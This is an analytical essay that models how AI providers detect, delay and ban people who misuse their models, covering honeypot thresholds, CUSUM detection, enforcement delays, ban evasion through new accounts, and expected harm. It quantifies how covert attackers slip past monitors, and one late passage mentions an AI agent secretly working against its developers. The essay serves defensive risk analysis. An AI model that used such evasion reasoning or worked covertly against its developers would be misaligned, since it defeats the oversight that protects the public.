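*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of insider threats to show how the threshold for flagging someone affects the detection time. In the model, a company sets up *honeypots*, decoys such as fake control panels that nobody needs for their job. Harmless employees sometimes visit one by accident, but malicious employees visit them more often. The company flags anyone who reaches the threshold of $K$ visits within a monitoring period.

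Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which an employee first visits each decoy, and $\lambda'$ the rate at which they return to one they have already visited. With $n$ decoys and a threshold of two visits, the employee makes the first visit at rate $n\lambda$. The second can be to any of the other decoys or to the same one again, so its rate is $(n-1)\lambda + \lambda'$. The mean detection time is the sum of the two mean waits:

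$$E[D] = \frac{1}{n\lambda} + \frac{1}{(n-1)\lambda + \lambda'}$$

Detection has become a stage model, with the provider waiting for its stages to finish instead of the attacker.

One of the paper's illustrative scenarios has two decoys. A malicious employee has rates of 0.5 and 2 per week, and a harmless one has rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per week. The mean detection time is 1.4 weeks for the malicious employee and 11.7 weeks for the harmless one. Over six weeks, the company flags 99.6% of malicious employees, but also 27.7% of harmless ones.

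Requiring a third visit reduces the share of harmless employees flagged to 5.6%, and the company still flags 99.5% of malicious ones. Among the malicious employees it flags, the average time to detection rises only from 1.38 to 1.60 weeks. This favourable result assumes that malicious employees keep returning to the same decoy and that harmless ones never visit a decoy three times.

A higher threshold doesn't always reduce false alarms once the company adjusts everything else. In another scenario, harmless employees are more curious and malicious ones are slower to make a third visit. To keep flagging 99% of malicious employees with a threshold of three, the company needs two decoys instead of one. It then flags 22% of harmless employees, compared with 14% under the threshold of two. Mehrani and colleagues chose all these rates for illustration, so the percentages are not estimates for any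 real company.

The threshold also changes how much detection times vary. Suppose the provider in the running example needs several flags before it can act, and flags come often enough to keep the mean detection time at 10 days.

| Flags needed (illustrative example) | Escape probability, project of exactly 5 days | Escape probability, project of exactly 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 5.0% |
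| 2 | 74% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.09% |

Requiring more flags makes detection times more regular. Very late detections become rare, which helps the provider against long projects, but so do very early ones, which hurts it against short projects. A single strong piece of evidence should therefore still be enough to trigger an alarm.

### The price of few false alarms

Statisticians have a standard method for adding up evidence of this kind, which grew out of quality control in factories. As the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 under the name CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each query gets a score, $Z_i$, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that query would be from an attacker than from an ordinary user. The detector keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

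$$W_i = \max(0,\; W_{i-1} + Z_i)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_i$ reaches a threshold. Because $W_i$ cannot fall below zero, a long harmless history does not offset later misuse.

Suppose a weak filter reacts to 5.5% of an attacker's queries and 1% of an ordinary user's. Each reaction adds $\log 5.5$, or 1.70, to the total, and each query without a reaction subtracts 0.047. The attacker's total rises by about 0.05 per query on average, while an ordinary user's total drifts down to zero and stays near it. The attacker's average gain is called the *information* per query and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

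A lower threshold catches attackers sooner but raises more false alarms. Gary Lorden, the statistician whose work the review covers, found the best trade-off anyone can achieve. Let $\gamma$ be the mean number of queries between false alarms and $I$ the information per query. When false alarms are rare, the smallest possible average delay in the worst case is about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{I}$$

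CUSUM attains the minimum detection delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets the threshold at $\log\gamma$. The total climbs by $I$ per query on average, so it reaches the threshold after about $\log\gamma / I$ queries.

With 0.05 nats per query, allowing one false alarm per million queries means an average detection delay of about 276 queries, and allowing one per 100,000 means about 230. At ten queries a day, 276 queries take almost 28 days. A 30-day project would be nearly complete by then, and because the delay varies around its average, many attackers would finish before they were detected.

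Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 46 queries to the delay. For the same reason, loosening the threshold is a poor way to speed up detection. To halve the 276 queries, the provider would have to accept a false alarm every thousand queries instead of every million, which its reviewers might not be able to handle. Doubling the information per query would also halve the delay, without adding false alarms. The provider therefore has more to gain from better evidence, which it could get, for example, by reading whole conversations.

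The formula has been accurate on real signals. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) used a CUSUM detector to recognise unknown ships from small peculiarities in their radio transmissions. The threshold divided by the average evidence per transmission gave a predicted delay of 16.9 transmissions, and the measured delay was 16.4. Across a wide range of thresholds, the prediction was within 10% of the measured median.

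The same test compared CUSUM with a detector that relied on a single suspicious transmission, with both set to raise false alarms in 5% of trials. The single-transmission detector raised its alarms sooner, after 10.8 transmissions instead of CUSUM's 17.4, but it caught only 65.9% of unknown ships within the trial, while CUSUM caught 85.3%.

Misuse is a harder problem than ship radios, because calculating the scores requires knowing how attackers behave as well as how ordinary users do. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (Grana, Wolpert and colleagues, 2016) measures how much this knowledge helps in simulated computer networks. In its model, a computer controlled by an attacker keeps sending its normal messages and adds malicious ones at a much lower rate. When two detectors caught the same share of attacks, the one with a model of the attacker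 never raised more false alarms than the one that looked only for departures from normal traffic, and often raised fewer.

Misuse that adds only slightly to normal traffic provides little information for detection. If suspicious events normally occur at rate $b$ and misuse adds a much smaller rate $v$, the information per unit of time is about $v^2/2b$. Halving $v$ cuts this to a quarter, so detection takes about four times as long. If each harmful query instead had a constant chance of being detected, halving the rate would only double the detection time.

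Lorden's rule also assumes that the attacker's behaviour doesn't depend on the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows how rare the detector's false alarms have to be and adjusts to it. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to $\gamma$ itself, so making false alarms ten times rarer can make detection take ten times as long.

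Such an attacker has to behave more like an ordinary user, which presumably limits what they can achieve. Ramtin and colleagues account for this by assuming that damage per observation shrinks as the attacker's behaviour approaches normal. In a race model, the attacker's project takes longer instead, and the attacker gains only if detection slows down by more than the project does.

### Attackers who differ

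So far every attacker has faced the same chance of detection. In practice, some are careless, and some work on projects that the monitor happens to recognise easily. Suppose every project takes exactly 30 days, bans are immediate, and the detection rate averages 0.1 per day across attackers. If all attackers have that same rate, 5.0% escape. If each attacker instead has a constant rate $G$ of their own, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with the same mean, the escape probability is

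$$E\left[e^{-30G}\right] = \frac{1}{1 + 30 \times 0.1} = 25\%$$

Careful attackers raise the overall escape rate more than careless attackers lower it. An attacker with the average detection rate escapes about 5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an attacker with twice that detection rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. About a quarter of attackers have a detection rate below 0.03 per day, and they account for most escapes.

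Variation in detection rates also reduces the benefit of more monitoring. Doubling every attacker's detection rate cuts the escape probability from 5.0% to 0.2% if the rates are all the same, but only from 25% to 14% if they vary in this way. Cutting it from 25% to 5% would require raising detection rates to more than six times their original level. In the original running example, where completion times vary too, the same spread of detection rates raises the completion probability from 25% to 39%.

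As with the computers in Holm's study, the group's hazard falls over time even though no individual's does. It falls from 0.1 per day at the start to 0.05 by day 10 and 0.025 by day 30. The provider catches half of all attackers within 10 days, but a few last so long that the mean detection time is infinite. An average rate of 0.1 per day therefore doesn't imply an average detection time of 10 days.

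Some attackers may have a detection rate of exactly zero. If they make up a share $q$ of all attackers and would all finish eventually, the completion probability is

$$P(C < D+E) = q + (1-q)\,P(C < D+E \mid \text{detectable})$$

and it cannot fall below $q$. Suppose the provider can never detect 10% of attackers and detects the rest at 0.1 per day. In the 30-day project, 14.5% of attackers finish. Doubling the detection rate lowers this to 10.2%, and any further increase achieves almost nothing.

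Even a small share of undetectable attackers matters when detection is otherwise good. In the argument about biological weapons, the monitor misses 0.6% of attackers over 100 queries. If 2% of attackers are undetectable, the escape probability rises to 2.6%, and about three quarters of those who escape are people the monitor could never have caught.

A detector's design can leave it unable to detect some attacks. Magnet recognises only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance. In the honeypot model, a company with one decoy and a threshold of two visits never detects an employee who visits the decoy only once.

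If a test ends too soon, targets that the detector would eventually catch can look like ones it can't catch. At the highest threshold in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, the detector missed 37% of unknown ships, but each trial lasted only 50 transmissions and the formula predicts an average delay of 39. Many of those ships would have set off the alarm in a longer trial. The 25% of attacks that Magnet missed could also include some that it would have caught after more conversations. The provider would need a different monitor to catch the rest, and it is hard to estimate how many there are because the provider's records don't identify undetected attackers.

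## From detection to ban, and return after a ban

In the model so far, the provider bans an attacker the moment it detects them, and the attacker never returns. In practice, bans take time and banned attackers sometimes come back.

### The enforcement delay

Let every ban take effect a fixed $m$ days after detection. To stop an attacker, the provider first has to detect them before they finish, which in the simplest race happens with probability $g/(a+g)$. The attacker then has to go another $m$ days without finishing. Because a constant hazard has no memory, the chance of this is $e^{-am}$ no matter when detection came. Multiplying the two gives

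$$P(\text{stopped}) = \frac{g}{a+g}\,e^{-am}$$

Adding up over all possible detection times $t$ leads to the same formula:

$$\int_0^\infty g e^{-gt}\,e^{-a(t+m)}\,dt = \frac{g}{a+g}\,e^{-am}$$

In the running example, a delay of two days raises the completion probability from 25% to 30%, and a delay of ten days raises it to 46%. In the much faster example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, a mitigation delay of 30 seconds lowers the share of harms prevented from 83% to 46%.

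Better detection can make up for only part of this loss. As $g$ grows, the first factor approaches 1 but $e^{-am}$ does not change, so the provider can never stop more than a fraction $e^{-am}$ of attackers. This ceiling is 55% in the paper's example. In the running example, a ten-day delay puts it at 72%, so 28% of attackers finish even if the provider detects every one of them immediately. If the provider instead takes ten days on average to detect attackers but bans them as soon as it does, only 25% finish.

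*When to Invest in Security?* opens with a case of fast detection and slow response. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked a Rome-bound Ethiopian Airlines flight and told ground control himself. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not start work until 8 a.m.

For other distributions of completion times, the ceiling is $P(C > m)$, the share of attackers who need longer than the delay. The ceiling is much higher for attackers who have to work through several stages, since few of them finish within days of starting.

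| Enforcement delay (illustrative example) | Completion, one stage | Completion, five stages | One stage, instant detection | Five stages, instant detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 days | 30% | 12% | 6.4% | under 0.01% |
| 10 days | 46% | 25% | 28% | 2.8% |
| 20 days | 61% | 51% | 49% | 24% |

A ten-day delay between detection and ban still more than doubles the probability that a five-stage attacker finishes. Many of these attackers are already in their last stages when the provider detects them, and need only a few more days.

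In the one-stage example, a day of fixed delay also lets more attackers finish than a day of average detection time. With a mean ban time of 20 days, 40% of attackers finish when it is all detection time, 46% when half of it is fixed delay, and 49% when it is all fixed delay. An exponential detection time is often very short, so the provider stops some attackers early, whereas a fixed delay gives every attacker the same extra days.

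For the same reason, a varying delay is better for the provider than a fixed one with the same mean. If half of all cases take no time and the other half take 20 days, 43% of attackers finish, compared with 46% under a fixed 10-day delay. This assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the attacker. If reviewers take longest over the most skilled attackers, whose conversations may be the hardest to judge, the advantage could disappear.

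Much of the delay probably comes from human judgement. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and reviewers had to decide whether its owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police because they saw no sign of credible and imminent planning, according to a letter to the Canadian government by OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026). O'Leary does not say how long the review took. Any time a case spends waiting for a reviewer adds to the delay.

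A provider can avoid most of the delay by suspending the account first and investigating afterwards. This stops the attacker's work on the service at detection, however long the review takes, but it also locks out harmless users whom the provider suspects by mistake. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI had closed for "Cyber Abuse". The company apologised and restored it after 11 days.

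Faster enforcement helps only if detection comes early enough. *When to Invest in Security?* found exact discovery times for 150 cases of hacking or malware in a public database of security incidents, with an average of 198 days. Only five cases had an exact time for the data theft. Four of those also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the data was stolen before anyone noticed, so even an instant response would have been too late. However, the database consists of publicly disclosed breaches and presumably leaves out most attacks that defenders stopped in time.

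### Detection in time

EASI, the Sandia method for nuclear sites, calculates how much of a site's detection comes early enough. It models an intruder moving along a path with sensors at known points. Bennett and Sasser (1978) set out the calculation in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*.

It starts with the probability of an alarm at each sensor, $P(A_i)$, which is the chance that the sensor notices the intruder multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards. It then compares the time the intruder still needs from that point with the time the guards need to respond. EASI treats the two times as independent and normally distributed, so their difference also has a normal distribution, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The guards arrive in time if the difference is positive. To save work on a pocket calculator, EASI approximates the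 probability of this as

$$P(R \mid A_i) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.7\mu/\sigma}}$$

With several sensors, the guards respond to the first alarm that reaches them. The probability of interrupting the intruder is therefore a sum over the sensors, in which each term includes the chance that all earlier ones failed:

$$P(I) = \sum_i P(R \mid A_i)\,P(A_i)\prod_{j<i}\bigl(1-P(A_j)\bigr)$$

In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors. A camera outside has a 30% chance of detecting them, and a sensor at each door has a 97% chance. An alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they need four minutes to respond. Under the formula's assumptions, at least one alarm gets through in almost 99% of attempts, but the probability of interruption is only 35%. This is because the saboteur needs another 7.6 minutes after passing the camera, but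 only 3.6 minutes after the first door and six seconds after the second.

The sensor at the second door therefore adds almost nothing. Raising the camera's chance of detection from 30% to 80% increases the probability of interruption to 75%, and cutting the response time to two minutes increases it to 91%.

The same calculation works for a ban. In another example with illustrative numbers, a 30-day project becomes recognisable at three points, when the attacker still needs 25, 12 and 3 days. The monitor has a 50%, 70% and 80% chance of detecting the attacker at these points, and the provider always takes five days from detection to ban.

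The monitor misses an attacker at all three points with probability $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.03$, so it detects 97% of attackers. But a ban that follows detection at the third point comes two days after the attacker has finished. Only detection at the first two points leads to a ban in time, so the provider stops $1 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 85\%$ of attackers. The monitor detects another 12% too late to stop them.

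The *latest useful detection time* in this project is day 25, five days before the end. Physical security has a similar term, the critical detection point. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) defines it as the last detection point on the intruder's path where the response takes less time than the intruder needs to finish. A perfect monitor at the third point would leave the 85% unchanged, but raising the second point's chance of detection from 70% to 80% would increase it to 90%.

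Reducing the delay can make another detection point early enough to count. If the provider took two days instead of five, the third point would count and the provider would stop all 97%. But cutting the delay from 11 days to four would gain nothing, since only the first two points count in either case. With a delay of more than 12 days, only the first point counts and the share stopped falls to 50%.

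*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, works through a similar sequence for an attack on a plutonium store. When guards need 146 seconds to respond, the critical detection point is the run to the reactor building, and the probability of interruption is 54%. If they need 90 seconds, the critical detection point moves to the building's vehicle doors and the probability rises to 88%. Adding obstacles that delay the attackers by two more minutes at the target moves the point to the last door and raises the probability to 99%. After that, an additional sensor on the inner fence makes no visible difference.

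The 54% is low even though the sensors on the run to the building have an 80% chance of detecting the intruder. The intruder needs another 164 seconds from there, which leaves the guards a margin of only 18 seconds, and their response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds. When times vary this much, detection shortly before the latest useful time often fails to stop the intruder, while detection shortly after it sometimes succeeds. These two effects can cancel out, as they nearly do in the AI example if the three remaining times have standard deviations of 5, 4 and 2 days and the delay has a standard deviation of 2 days. The provider then stops 86% of attackers, almost the same as with fixed times.

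EASI is easier to apply to a building than to an AI service. Engineers can measure how long it takes to break down a door, but an AI provider usually doesn't know how much more help an attacker needs. EASI also evaluates only one path at a time. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a later version for personal computers, recommends examining every path if the site is simple enough. An AI provider has no equivalent of a floor plan from which to list the ways someone could use a model to carry out a project.

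The *probability of interruption* also covers only the guards' arrival. Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards can at least delay the intruder until help comes, and *Path Analysis* multiplies the probability of interruption by a separate probability of neutralisation. Anyone who ends a race model with the ban similarly assumes that a banned attacker stays away.

### Coming back after a ban

The person whose account OpenAI banned in June 2025 carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Police say the shooter killed eight people and then herself, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but O'Leary writes that the company found the shooter's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary's letter does not describe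 how the shooter used that account, so the case is evidence about returning after a ban, not about how much ChatGPT helped.

The model can include re-entry by giving a banned attacker a probability $r$ of returning after each ban. An attacker with five equal stages finishes 9.5% of the time if bans are immediate and final. If $r$ is 80%, and we assume for now that the provider detects the new account no faster than the old one, the attacker's chance of finishing depends on how much completed work survives each ban.

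If the ban destroys all progress, the attacker starts again from the first stage. Let $Q = 9.5\%$ be the chance of finishing on a single account, and $P$ the chance of ever finishing. The attacker either finishes on the current account or gets banned, returns with probability $r$, and then has the same chance $P$ as at the beginning:

$$P = Q + (1-Q)\,r\,P \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{Q}{1-r(1-Q)} \approx 35\%$$

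If the attacker keeps all progress, they resume in the stage they had reached. The time they had spent on that stage makes no difference, because each stage has a constant hazard. A ban from which the attacker returns therefore changes nothing, and only the final ban matters. Final bans arrive at rate $g(1-r)$, or 0.02 per day, so this rate takes the place of $g$ in the stage formula:

$$P = \left(\frac{s}{s+g(1-r)}\right)^5 = \left(\frac{1/6}{1/6+0.02}\right)^5 \approx 57\%$$

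An 80% chance of re-entry thus has the same effect as making detection five times slower, from a mean of 10 days to 50.

| Chance of re-entry (illustrative example) | Five stages, progress lost | Five stages, progress kept | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| 80% | 35% | 57% | 63% |
| 95% | 68% | 86% | 87% |

The one-stage attacker needs only one column because, under a constant hazard, it has no partial progress to lose. Enforcement delays make re-entry more harmful because the attacker gets the extra days on every account. With an 80% chance of re-entry and a ten-day delay, the one-stage attacker finishes 81% of the time.

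In most cases attackers probably keep much of their progress, because a ban cannot delete answers they have saved. But some progress may exist only in the account. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report on a wave of ChatGPT account closures, describes users who lost access to chat histories and work they had built up over a long time. In this example, an attacker who loses only some progress has a completion probability between 35% and 57%.

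Losing progress can even help an attacker. Physicists have studied a related problem in which a searcher looking for a target may die at any time and sometimes has to restart. *Search and escape of mortal random walkers* (2024) finds that a moderate rate of restarts can maximise the chance of reaching the target, because it brings back searchers who have wandered off. In the race model, 80% of bans act as restarts and 20% as deaths. *Effects of mortality on stochastic search processes with resetting* (2022) derives a searcher's chance of success with restarts from the chance without them. The formula for lost progress does the same for an attacker, and it holds for any pattern of completion times if $Q = E[e^{-gC}]$.

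Having to start afresh after a ban can help an attacker who picks one of two approaches at random at every new start. In one example, the approaches take five and 55 days on average, both with a constant hazard. With an 80% chance of re-entry after each ban, the attacker finishes 69% of the time if they resume the old approach, but 78% of the time if they have to start afresh, because they sometimes switch from the slow approach to the fast one. When every start leads to the same five stages, restarting can only lower the attacker's chance of finishing.

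### What the provider knows about returning attackers

The best data on how users return after a ban come from Wikipedia. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened a second account that moderators later banned too. The median gap between the first ban and the new account was just under five days, but it varied widely. The first accounts had been active for a median of 18 days, compared with three and a half days for the second accounts.

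If the second ban generally comes about five times sooner, re-entry is much less dangerous than the table suggests. With an 80% chance of re-entry, raising the detection hazard in the five-stage example from 0.1 to 0.5 per day after the first ban reduces completion from 57% to 24% if the attacker keeps their progress. If they lose it, completion falls from 35% to 10%, and coming back achieves almost nothing.

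The Wikipedia figures probably make second bans look faster than they are. Niverthi and colleagues included only returning users whom moderators had identified and banned again, so anyone who came back unnoticed is missing. According to official Reddit statistics they cite, moderators there identify only about 10% of ban evaders. Even in the Wikipedia sample, the second account lasted longer than the first in 31.8% of pairs.

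People who return after a ban may also have been harder to detect in the first place. Banned accounts whose owners came back had been active for a median of 18 days, compared with four hours for those whose owners, as far as moderators knew, did not. Giving every attacker the average re-entry rate can underestimate how many finish. For example, if attackers must complete five stages and keep their progress after a ban, 33% finish when half never return and half return after 80% of bans. Only 21% finish when they all return at the average rate of 40%. The gap would be larger if the half who return were also harder to detect.

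Re-entry causes a further problem for a detector that builds up suspicion over time, because a new account starts with a clean record. Suppose that detection always takes 12 days and the project always takes 30. Without re-entry, the provider stops everyone. If attackers have an 80% chance of returning after each ban and keep their progress, they have to return twice to finish, and 64% do. To avoid this, the provider has to link the accounts so that earlier flags still count.

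New accounts can be linked to banned ones to some extent. Niverthi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise returning users after three edits by comparing the new account with accounts that moderators had already banned. Given one returning user and one harmless new user, it ranked the returning user as more suspicious about 85% of the time. That is useful for deciding which accounts to look at first, but banning people based on this ranking alone would hit many innocent users, because harmless newcomers vastly outnumber returning attackers.

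### Removing a person, an account or some time

A ban that removes a person sets $r$ to zero. Such a ban requires knowing who is behind an account, which is why the safeguards in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues include identity checks. They expect these checks to make it hard for a banned novice to open a new account, and they think an attempt will likely look suspicious. If they are right, the checks would lower the chance of re-entry and speed up detection of those who try.

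Other measures make new accounts harder to get but do not identify the user. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began in early November 2026 to limit the number of paid accounts per device and payment card.

False links between accounts matter more when a provider relies more on such links. 凤凰网 reports that a subscriber to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan lost their account because of a supposed connection to one that OpenAI had closed earlier. The user denied ever having another account and said that OpenAI rejected their appeal within about an hour. Nobody outside the company can check this claim. But mistakenly banning a person is worse than mistakenly banning an account, because it can shut a harmless user out for good instead of removing only that account.

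Banning one account may have little effect on an attacker who has many. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported on an operation that Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. At its peak, the operation used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly three million exchanges a day. Banning one account would have removed less than 0.03% of them. But if detecting one account exposes the rest, the provider has thousands of chances to discover the whole operation.

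Some bans only delay the attacker. A five-stage attacker who always returns and keeps their progress is certain to finish eventually. On average, they need 30 days of active work and receive three bans. If each ban delays them by five days, close to the median gap on Wikipedia, the project takes 45 days instead of 30. If they lose their progress at every ban, they need 95 days of active work and receive between nine and ten bans, so the project takes about 142 days including the gaps.

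The completion probability is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't measure this kind of delay. But the extra months give the attacker more time to lose interest or run out of money, and the police more time to find them. An attacker with a 2% chance per day of giving up has an 80% chance of returning after an 11-day gap, so part of the delay's effect is a lower chance of re-entry. Clymer and colleagues use time as their measure throughout and treat each ban as adding to the hours an attacker must spend.

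## From completion probability to expected harm

The completion probability counts a ban one step before the end as a success for the provider. This makes sense if an unfinished project does no harm, but many kinds of misuse do harm along the way. Someone who uses an AI model to write scam messages has no final step to reach and harms people every day until they lose access.

To cover such cases, let $w(t)$ be the rate at which an attacker causes harm $t$ days after their first misuse, provided they still have access, and let $B = D + E$ be the ban time. Each short interval $dt$ adds $w(t)\,dt$ to the harm if the attacker still has access at that moment, and nothing otherwise. Averaging over all possible ban times gives the expected harm per attempt:

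$$H = \int_0^\infty w(t)\,P(B > t)\,dt$$

Enforcement affects only the second factor, $P(B>t)$, and lowering it helps only at times when $w(t)$ is large. If an attacker does all their harm in the first week, a provider won't reduce that harm by getting much better at catching people in their third week.

### Three patterns of harm

The following examples keep the illustrative mean detection time of 10 days, with a constant detection hazard.

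If harm accrues at a constant rate of $c$ per day, expected harm is $c$ times the integral of $P(B>t)$. That integral is the mean ban time, so $H = c\,E[B]$. With a two-day enforcement delay, the mean ban time is 12 days, and the attacker does 12 days' worth of harm on average. For a given $c$, expected harm depends only on the mean ban time, regardless of how ban times vary around it or how much of it comes from detection rather than delay.

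The few attackers who last longest still do a large part of this harm. Without a delay, 5% of attackers remain undetected after 30 days and account for 20% of the total. If detection rates also differ between attackers, as in the earlier example with an infinite mean detection time, the expected harm is infinite too, though in reality something else would eventually end the scam.

The formula also assumes that the harm rate and the ban time are independent. Suppose half the attackers do 1 unit of harm per day and last 4 days on average, while the other half do 9 units per day and last 16 days. Multiplying the average rate of 5 units per day by the average time of 10 days gives 50 units per attacker, but the true average is 74. Phishing, in which criminals collect passwords through fake web pages, seems to follow this pattern. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that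 the largest 10% of attacks on customers of one financial company accounted for 89% of the victims, and that these large attacks were also good at outlasting countermeasures.

In other cases, all the harm comes at completion. If a completed project does harm $L$, then $w(t)$ is $L$ times the probability density of the completion time, and the integral becomes $L \times P(C < B)$. The completion probability is a special case of expected harm, and it depends on the whole distributions of $C$ and $B$. With exponential detection times, 9.5% of five-stage attackers finish, but only 2.8% would if detection always took exactly 10 days. A scammer would do the same expected harm under both systems.

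Harm can also occur early and be irreversible, as when an attacker gets the most dangerous information in the first few sessions. Suppose the share of the eventual harm that has occurred by day $t$ is $1-e^{-bt}$. With $b = 1$ per day, 63% of it occurs on the first day and 95% within three days. If the provider bans the attacker immediately on detection, the expected share of harm that occurs before the ban equals the completion probability in the simplest race for an attacker who needs one day on average instead of 30, which is $b/(b+g) = 1/1.1 \approx 91\%$. Halving the mean detection time to five days lowers the share only to 83%. The provider would need a mean detection time of one day to prevent half of the harm, and less than three hours to prevent 90%.

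| Pattern of harm (illustrative example) | Mean detection 10 days, no delay | Mean detection 5 days, no delay | Mean detection 10 days, 2-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10 days' worth | 5 days' worth | 12 days' worth |
| Only on completion, five stages | 9.5% of the maximum | 1.9% | 12% |
| Early, $b=1$ per day | 91% of the maximum | 83% | 99% |

Halving the detection time cuts the expected harm by half in the first row, four fifths in the second and less than a tenth in the third. The system in the last column prevents 97% of the harm from a scam that could otherwise have run for a year, and it stops 88% of the five-stage projects. But it prevents only about 1% of the early harm. Even perfect detection would prevent only 14%, because most of that harm occurs during the two-day delay.

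Epidemiologists use the same integral to decide whether isolating patients will stop an outbreak. In their version, $w(t)$ is how infectious a person is $t$ days after infection, and $P(B>t)$ is the chance that they have no symptoms yet. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley et al., 2004) estimates that less than 11% of SARS transmission happens before symptoms appear, compared with 30% to 50% for pandemic influenza. An outbreak grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average. If each would infect three others without isolation, perfect isolation at the first symptom would reduce this to less than 0.33 for SARS, and the outbreak would die out. For influenza, it would reduce this only to between 0.9 and 1.5, so the outbreak could keep growing.

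### Evidence on early harm

No one has published measurements of how quickly harm from AI misuse accrues, but researchers have measured this for phishing and social media posts. In the phishing attacks that Oest and colleagues studied, the first and last victims' visits were 21 hours apart on average. Security organisations detected an attack an average of nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. About 38% of victims' visits came after detection, so fully effective enforcement immediately after detection could have prevented at most that share. Preventing the rest would have required faster detection.

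*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of illegal posts that a platform removes at a constant hazard rate. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented at least 95% of the spread. When it took a day, it reduced the number of people who saw illegal content by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made practically no difference. The researchers estimated from platforms' own reports that average delays ranged from six days for TikTok to 286 days for YouTube.

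Removing real posts may achieve less than the simulation suggests. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* that Facebook's removals of news providers' posts prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement those posts would otherwise have received.

When a provider can't detect misuse much faster, it can get the same effect by slowing the harm. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), which also examined Facebook, suggests recommending new posts more slowly to give moderators more time. An AI provider could similarly limit how much help with sensitive subjects a new account gets in its first days. If this reduced $b$ from 1 to 0.1 per day, the share of harm done before the ban would fall from 91% to 50%, the same reduction as cutting the mean detection time from 10 days to one. However, the limit would slow every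 honest new user too.

Late removal prevents more harm when harm spreads from one person to the next. Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model harmful posts that each prompt $n$ further harmful posts on average, so that one original leads to $1/(1-n)$ posts, including itself. For typical posts on the more viral of the two Twitter topics they compared, where $n = 0.75$, their formula implies that removal after 24 hours prevents 14% of direct responses but reduces the total by 29%, because each prevented response would have led to others. On the less viral topic, where $n = 0.44$, removal prevents 20% of direct responses but reduces the total by only 13%.

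These figures assume that the platform also removes every follow-up post within 24 hours. An AI provider cannot remove an answer that people share outside its service.

### Harm after the ban

The integral includes harm only until access ends, but harm can continue after a ban. At least 7.4% of visitors to the phishing pages later suffered a fraudulent transaction, in some cases presumably after the page had gone offline. The simplest way to include such harm is to count it when a ban can no longer prevent it. A stolen password then adds to $w(t)$ at the time of the theft, weighted by the chance that someone will use it and by the loss that would follow. The formula still works with this change, and harm that unfolds over months can be counted early.

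The remaining difficulty is that harm after a ban may still be avoidable, but only by other measures. Suppose an attacker uses a model to make one fraudulent website a day, and each site stays online for 30 days and does one unit of harm per day. The provider bans the attacker on day 12. By then the attacker has made 12 sites, which will do 360 units of harm in total. Only 72 of those units have occurred by the time of the ban, and the other 80% come after it.

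The total is the number of sites multiplied by how long each one lasts, so getting sites taken down after 10 days instead of 30 reduces it to 120 units. To achieve the same reduction with bans alone, the provider would have to ban the attacker on day four. The provider may therefore prevent more harm by reporting the sites' addresses to web hosts than by banning the attacker a few days sooner.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar measure for a different problem, an AI agent that secretly works against its developers. Shutting the agent down doesn't undo the code it has already written, so the developer would also trace everything the agent has contributed since it was last known to be safe, and withhold that work until someone has rechecked it.

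### From one attempt to a year of attempts

If attackers make $n$ attempts per year on average and each does expected harm $H$, the expected harm per year is $nH$. This holds even if the attempts influence one another, because averages add whether or not the quantities are independent. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed version that multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.

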